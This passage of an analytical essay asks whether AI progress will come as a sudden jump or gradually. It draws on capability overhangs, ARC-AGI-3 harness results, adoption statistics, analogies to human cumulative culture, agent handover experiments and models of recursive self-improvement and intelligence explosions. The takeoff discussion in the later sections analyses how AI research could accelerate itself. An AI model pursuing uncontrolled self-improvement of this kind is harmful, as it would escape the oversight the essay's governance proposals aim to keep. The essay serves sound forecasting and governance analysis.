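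Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps lets a model complete long chains of reasoning that it could not complete before. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though it has learned no new steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models may learn to combine old skills in this way, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

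In small models, most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy probably came from ability the models already had. The missing condition was a way to pick out the right answers, which is easy to supply in mathematics and programming but not in most other work. Improvement came quickly in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, where accuracy on new problems had mostly levelled off after a quarter of the planned training, or about 35 updates to the model.

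This may not hold for the largest models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The base model's training data can't have included the proof, because it didn't exist yet, although the base model may have learned many of the steps.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one "harness" (the program that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% in another.

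The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, the material available to the model as it works. This method preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the runs that succeeded in both, OpenAI's harness used 49% less text and was about 3.7 times as fast. Losing track of earlier work seems to have limited the score much more than low reasoning effort did.

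The result shows that changing the conditions around a fixed model can release a large amount of measured ability at once, not that AI improved by 37 points that day. It also partly answers Kulveit's question, raised in his dispute with Pope, of how much AI systems would gain from better memory. The gain was large in these games, but they probably reward memory unusually well because a player who forgets a rule has to discover it again.

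Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol with settings similar to those it later used for Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and long conversations condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

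The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92 points. Changing the harness adds 31 of those points with Sol, or 37 with Astra, and the better model adds the rest. The harness therefore contributed between a third and two-fifths of the gain. This split is approximate because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also implies a starting score of about 13%, not 7.8%, so the two Sol scores may come from different sets of games.

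OpenAI published that account on 29 July. By early September, it had a new model that did better in the standard harness than Sol had with the extra settings. On this test, drawing out Sol's unused ability therefore improved results less than switching to the new model did.

It is also doubtful that the ability was ever unused outside the test, because OpenAI's customers could already turn on both settings for Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by accepting general settings open to all customers as fair, unlike a harness built for the benchmark. A mathematician who had to throw away most of her working after every line would also do badly, but we would not say she had gained an ability once she was allowed to keep it.

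### A steeper slope instead of a step

If reasoning models released a large overhang, broad measures of AI progress should show it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

The old rate must then have been about 8 points a year. By September 2026, the best models were about 17 points above the old trend, a lead equal to about two years of progress at the old rate. This large gain built up over nearly two and a half years, without a sudden jump.

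Stored capability could still produce a gradual rise if developers released it slowly, because they had to write problems with checkable answers and buy computing for longer training. But growth should then slow as the stock runs down. Suppose the stock was worth 20 points and developers released a third of what remained each year. Growth would jump from 8 points a year to almost 15, then slow to about 12 in the second year and 11 in the third. Epoch AI's figures show no such slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

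New models may have added stored capability as fast as training released it. Reinforcement learning may also have created new abilities, companies may have spent more, or AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research. The index can't separate these causes. The timing is also a problem, because the estimated change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Since few models ever hold the top score, the true date could easily be several months later. The evidence is consistent with an overhang that developers drew on gradually, but a new and lasting source of progress explains it at least as well.

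### Ability that people leave unused

The overhang OpenAI described in January 2026 is in how people use AI. OpenAI measured the text its models generate while working out a reply, as a sign of how demanding the request was. Among customers with the same ChatGPT Plus subscription, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber.

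Some business users have never tried AI features they already have. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search.

These numbers measure effort rather than value. Almost every product has a few customers who use it far more than the typical customer does, whether or not the others would benefit from using it more. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This is useful evidence, but people whose work suits those features would both use them more and gain more from them. OpenAI also has a financial interest in concluding that customers should use its product more.

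The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that if people use a chatbot a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it has not changed their lives. He suspects that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks a product many people need. If he is right, there is much less stored value than OpenAI implies, because people who have no use for a capability such as advanced mathematics are not underusing the model.

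Each explanation may be true of some people. Researchers could distinguish between the two by giving a random group of firms training and technical help, then checking whether their output rises. OpenAI's comparisons between heavy and typical users can't show which explanation is right.

A sudden release seems unlikely, since OpenAI itself thinks the gap may widen. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* that the finance chiefs Friar met at Davos thought adoption depended on financial returns, clean data and simpler computer systems. Firms have to build these up themselves, as early farmers had to build up tools and customs.

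Newer figures also point to slow adoption. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* (2026) by the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, AI would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. The pace could change, and the survey counts a firm that uses AI once the same as one that depends on it.

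### Size and speed

| Stored capability | Size | Speed of release |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools, to 2023 | Often 5 to 20 times the training, on particular tasks | Immediate once somebody found the method |
| Reasoning in small models | 25 to 29 points on one mathematics test | Dozens of training updates |
| Memory between steps on ARC-AGI-3 | 31 to 37 points | Immediate |
| Reasoning models, on Epoch AI's index | At most 17 points, or about two years of earlier progress | More than two years, with no slowdown yet |
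| Tools that people don't use | Unknown | Half a percentage point of US firms a month |

AI models do hold latent capacity, as the argument for a jump assumes. However, broad capabilities emerged gradually, and only narrow ones appeared suddenly. The waits were also short. New settings and prompts are so easy to try that developers usually find the useful ones within a couple of years, whereas ice-age people could do nothing about the climate for tens of thousands of years.

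Researchers can measure stored capability only after they have found a way to release it. Before anyone tried step-by-step prompts, an ordinary test would not have shown how much those prompts could improve performance. Small overhangs in the past make a large one less likely, but they can't rule out an ability that no one yet knows how to bring out.

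## Do AI systems face the limits that slowed human accumulation?

Prehistoric people accumulated knowledge slowly because there were few of them, much of what they knew died with them, and they copied one another imperfectly. They also seldom met people from outside their own network, and they could test many ideas only as fast as the seasons changed. The gradualist argument depends on AI progress being similarly limited by the slowest step in making, keeping and passing on knowledge. Some of the old limits hardly apply to AI, but others apply in a different form.

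| Limit on people | Does it bind AI? | What may still slow AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Few minds | Hardly | The computing power needed to run copies |
| Death | Not for a trained model | Working models keep little of what they learn |
| Poor copying | Not for the model itself | Agents lose information when they summarise their work |
| Weak contact | Hardly | Copies of one model may think too much alike |
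| Slow testing | Yes, in much of science | Experiments, computing power and human review |

### Many exact copies

Raising and teaching a person takes about two decades, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grew by 4% a year and AI effort grew 25-fold a year, AI that started at a thousandth of the human total would overtake people in a little over two years. Human effort would take about 82 years to grow 25-fold. This comparison assumes that AI work can replace human work, which is difficult to achieve. For example, if a system can't choose a good research question, running a million copies of it may not solve that problem.

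Exact copying also removes the loss that Henrich thought had cost the Tasmanians their complex tools. For copies of a model, the copying loss α in his equation is zero, which leaves

change in average skill = β(0.577 + ln N)

The change is positive even for a single learner (N = 1), so there is no minimum population below which skills decay.

But the same equation suggests that adding many more copies brings modest gains. A thousand copies would improve by about 7.5β in each generation and a million by about 14.4β, so a thousand times as many copies would less than double the gain. The variation among learners, β, may also be small, because copies of one model were trained identically. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers even less varied. Developers can counter this by mixing different models or giving copies different tasks. Henrich's equation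 leaves out the division of labour, which may be the main advantage of having a million researchers.

### A head start from the human record

AI systems start with a culture overhang, the store of recorded human knowledge, which could lead to two quite different futures.

In one scenario, AI catches up with human knowledge quickly and then slows down. People have spent generations shaping their knowledge so that others can learn it, pass it on and combine it. A textbook, for example, puts the easy ideas first and leaves out most of the mistakes that led to them. If AI systems learn in a broadly similar way to people, they benefit from this preparation, but nobody has done the same for knowledge that is still undiscovered. AI would therefore reach the limits of human knowledge quickly, make the easy discoveries just beyond them, and then find further progress much harder.

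Another argument is that AI would get a larger boost than early humans did. The first people with language had little knowledge to inherit, while an AI system that became able to use human knowledge well would have whole libraries to draw on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on a great deal of internet text but did not understand it well enough to judge which of two rival scientists had the better argument. Once a system could reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, everything it had been trained on might become much more useful at once.

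Small differences in the ability to learn can also compound. If many copies of a bright 12-year-old had a thousand years and the whole internet but never aged, they might produce nothing new, because they would choose poor projects and divide the work badly. Copies of the same person at 19 might do far better. If AI systems are approaching a threshold like this, a small improvement in judgement could let them use a great deal of stored knowledge.

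The second future fits the definition of an overhang well, with recorded knowledge as the stored capacity and judgement as the missing condition. Its weakness is that judgement can improve gradually. Developers can use today's models to select and write training data for later models, so they can put each small improvement to use before the next one arrives. A jump would require judgement to be of little use until it was nearly complete.

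The amount of data also matters less than the ideas in it. If people in 1500 had recorded and labelled everything they did, an AI system trained on those records would have had plenty of data but no calculus or germ theory. Today's models get a head start from centuries of human work, but only once. It is still unclear whether their progress will slow after that. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown so far, but many of the clearest advances beyond existing knowledge are in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

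### Would AI need to learn from others at all?

Rohin Shah thinks the way humans accumulated knowledge may not suit AI. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the penalty for having a larger brain rises with the square of the brain's size, so spreading learning over many individuals who copy one another works better than growing very large brains. Shah expects the cost of an AI system to rise only in proportion to its size, and AI systems need not die of old age.

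His comparison assumes that discovering each unit of knowledge takes one unit of asocial learning. The table applies this to 100 units of knowledge, where K is the resources needed for one unit of learning in the smallest possible mind. In the second row, each mind makes one discovery and has two units of social learning, which let it learn what the others found.

| Arrangement | Cost rises in proportion to size | Cost rises with the square of size |
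|---|---|---|
| One mind makes all 100 discoveries | 100K | 10,000K |
| 100 minds make one discovery each and share them | 300K | 900K |

If cost rises in proportion to a mind's size, one large mind is cheapest, because social learning adds cost without adding discoveries. If cost rises with the square of size, a group is much cheaper. A hardware shortage raises K but doesn't change which arrangement is cheaper.

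This is a good reason not to assume that AI needs anything like a tribe, but the comparison leaves out time. One mind making the discoveries one after another could take 100 times as long as a group working in parallel, so a developer in a hurry might pay for the group anyway.

Shah's assumption of proportional costs is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that about ten times the training compute adds 15 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If each point represented a fixed amount of knowledge, continually enlarging a single mind would soon become far too expensive. But nobody knows how much knowledge a point represents, so the estimate weakens the assumption without refuting it.

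### What agents lose when they hand over

A trained model's settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns during use has to fit into its context or into notes kept outside the model. When the context fills up, or when one AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) takes over from another, a short summary often replaces the full experience, which brings back the problem of poor copying.

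Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much gets lost in handovers. One of the weaker models won 0.6% of the time without help, but 96% of the time after reading a statement of the rules in at most 300 characters. Failure in these games therefore comes mostly from not knowing the rules.

In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, each leaving a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The starting position changed each time, so a note was useful only if it contained something true of the game in general.

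All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For most of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth try. The chains lost from 19% of what the single agents had learned, for GPT-6 Astra, to 48%, for a much weaker model.

Liu then changed the handover one part at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, over the last four tries at the ten games where its chains lost most:

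| What the player has to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one new try | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of all earlier tries | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier tries | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as a player who remembered everything, so changing the agent did not itself hurt performance. Most of the drop in performance came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules become clear only after several tries, and an agent that doesn't yet understand a clue has no reason to write it down. The next agent then can't combine that clue with its own. Telling agents to revise the old note or keep an organised ledger helped little.

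The notes also show why the chains learned more slowly. A correct fact in one of Sol's notes was lost from the next 11% of the time, and a missing fact was added 14% of the time. If we ignore false statements, losses and additions should balance when the notes contain 14/(14 + 11), or 56%, of the facts. The actual share levelled off at about 50% after five tries, although average scores kept rising until the last try. Henrich's account of Tasmania has a similar balance between loss and discovery. Unlike the Tasmanians, AI developers can keep a full record to go back to if they pay for the storage.

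That remedy may be harder to apply in real work. Eight short games fit into a model's context, but the record of a year's research might not, and somebody would then have to choose what to leave out. The losses were largest in games that a model could only just learn. Sol's chains lost almost nothing (0.03 points) in games that its single agent solved within two tries, but about 1 point in games where that agent needed more than four tries or never succeeded. New research is difficult in much the same way, so handovers may fail most often in the work where accumulation is most important.

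People did better in the experiment that inspired Liu's, where chains of players learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited tries. But each player in a chain had two tries, and Liu's agents also faced a new starting position every time, so the results don't show that people are better at passing on what they know.

### Do groups of agents build on earlier work?

Liu's chains had to recover rules that somebody else had invented. Other researchers have looked for something closer to cumulative culture.

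In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), AI agents gather food, talk, reproduce and die after a limited lifespan. They can also write texts that outlast them and that other agents can read and change. Agents built on some of these texts, producing branching series of versions, and developed shared rules and a division of labour. Lasting texts supported this complexity, much as writing helped human societies. But the agents had already learned about laws and institutions from human writing, so they may have remembered some of their apparent inventions. The findings are also less secure because another AI system interpreted the records.

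*GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents that invent languages. New agents could learn some of these languages, including agents that could not construct one alone. This meets part of the definition of cumulative culture, because those learners acquired something they could not have invented themselves. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients necessary for it. Showing that the languages keep improving over many generations would be a further step.

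In a third experiment, *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), a group of different models proposes solutions to reasoning problems, and a solution enters the shared store only if all the models checking it agree. The researchers then train the models on the stored solutions. Performance improved over repeated rounds on four sets of problems, and lasting gains depended on both the checking and the training. This is the closest of the three experiments to the human process, because the learners themselves change. The method's success in fields without clear answers would depend on whether models can recognise good work, since a group that shares a mistaken belief could agree on a wrong solution and then learn it.

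When AI agents pass advice to their successors, their culture can get worse as well as better. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of a group advised its successors for ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment measured cooperation rather than knowledge.

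AI agents can read one another's work instantly, which removes the isolation that held back small human groups, but close contact has drawbacks too. Research cited in *TerraLingua* found that groups of language models innovate most when only some of their members are connected. If every agent learns of the first promising idea at once, fewer may keep looking for a better one.

### Waiting for the world to answer

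However many copies there are, some questions need an experiment. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through possible ideas, of which only a fraction r are useful. An agent with intelligence b, between 0 and 1, picks the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of testing a useful idea is then

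b + (1 − b)r

The next table compares a very intelligent agent (b = 0.9) with an ordinary one (b = 0.1).

| Share of ideas that are useful | Very intelligent agent | Ordinary agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90% | 11% | 8.3 times |

The speed-up can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), however rare useful ideas become. Better choices also don't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, but 902 when each took 100.

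But the ceiling depends on the numbers Luuk assigns. If an ordinary scientist's intelligence is 0.001 rather than 0.1, the ceiling rises from nine times to 900 times, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The model also holds the length of each test fixed, but a cleverer researcher might find a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once. Even when a test can't be shortened, as with wheat that takes months to ripen, someone who plants ten thousand plots learns much more from each harvest than someone who plants ten.

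Human review adds another delay. When Luuk made some steps in the fast, digital version wait for permission, the very intelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The more intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its schedule. Governments and local residents can also cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

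Luuk accepts that these limits are weaker for purely digital work. This exception matters because AI research is largely digital. Researchers can test a new training method without waiting for a harvest or a clinical trial, but they still need enough computers, and a large training run can take months.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies are producing much more code than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

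Research may speed up much less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take three-quarters as long, a speed-up of about 1.33 times. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even where AI does produce more code, writing it may no longer be the slowest step, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

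Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
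2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's index. It is the number they know least about.
3. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** They estimate this at 6.5, from the same relationship between compute and index scores.

The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the time of the earlier release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive.

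| Increase in research productivity over 16 points | Increase per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's estimate) | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15% |

The first two rows match the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, a group that measures AI abilities. Even the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, is well below the threshold. That figure also describes how much AI helps people with their tasks, and researchers' time is only one input to research. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would add only about 3% per point.

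But the threshold is as uncertain as the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the 9% in the table. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on which rough estimates they combine.

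The feedback is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. An average over 16 data points could easily obscure a much larger effect in the last few.

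Several limits could still interrupt the loop. AI might improve only part of the research process. For example, if a training method has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so AI systems might find better methods that bring little benefit until more chips are available. AI systems might also become excellent at tasks with checkable answers while their broader abilities improve more slowly. In all these cases, AI research could speed up for a while and then slow down again, limited by whatever had not improved.

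### How short can the loop get?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines the "generation time", which is the time it takes to go once around such a loop. Many models of AI takeoff let improvements feed back continuously, and some then predict infinite capability at a definite date, just as Kremer's equation predicts infinite population. Real improvements arrive in steps, because each system must be built and trained before it can help with the next one.

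In Ord's analysis, growth can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the time each improvement takes shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the first improvement took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. But if no improvement can take less than a month, only a finite number fit into any fixed period, however large each one is.

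Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. AI agents can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains probably run out unless the model itself improves. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing new chip-making machines can take decades. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the systems approached some limit.

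A minimum generation time for AI supports gradualism less than it may seem to. If each generation took a month and doubled capability, AI systems would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year. Human generations last around 25 years, and better technology has done little to shorten them. AI could therefore build up knowledge far faster than people did, even if its growth never approached infinity.

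*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more modest forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, roughly ten times the usual pace. It forecasts smaller gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If the pace rises only with the square root of research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work, a tenfold increase would take 100 times the effort. AI labour growing 25-fold a year would increase that much in about 17 months. Discoveries also tend to get harder, so the effort would have to keep growing just to maintain the pace.

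Luuk's argument about experiments is compatible with a decade of extraordinary change. His ceiling for the agents in the table is a ninefold speed-up, which would fit 90 years of progress into ten. His model does count against a takeoff within days or weeks when that takeoff depends on physical experiments.

A few months of data wouldn't reveal which course AI was on. Capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and even if that pattern continued, it would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning.
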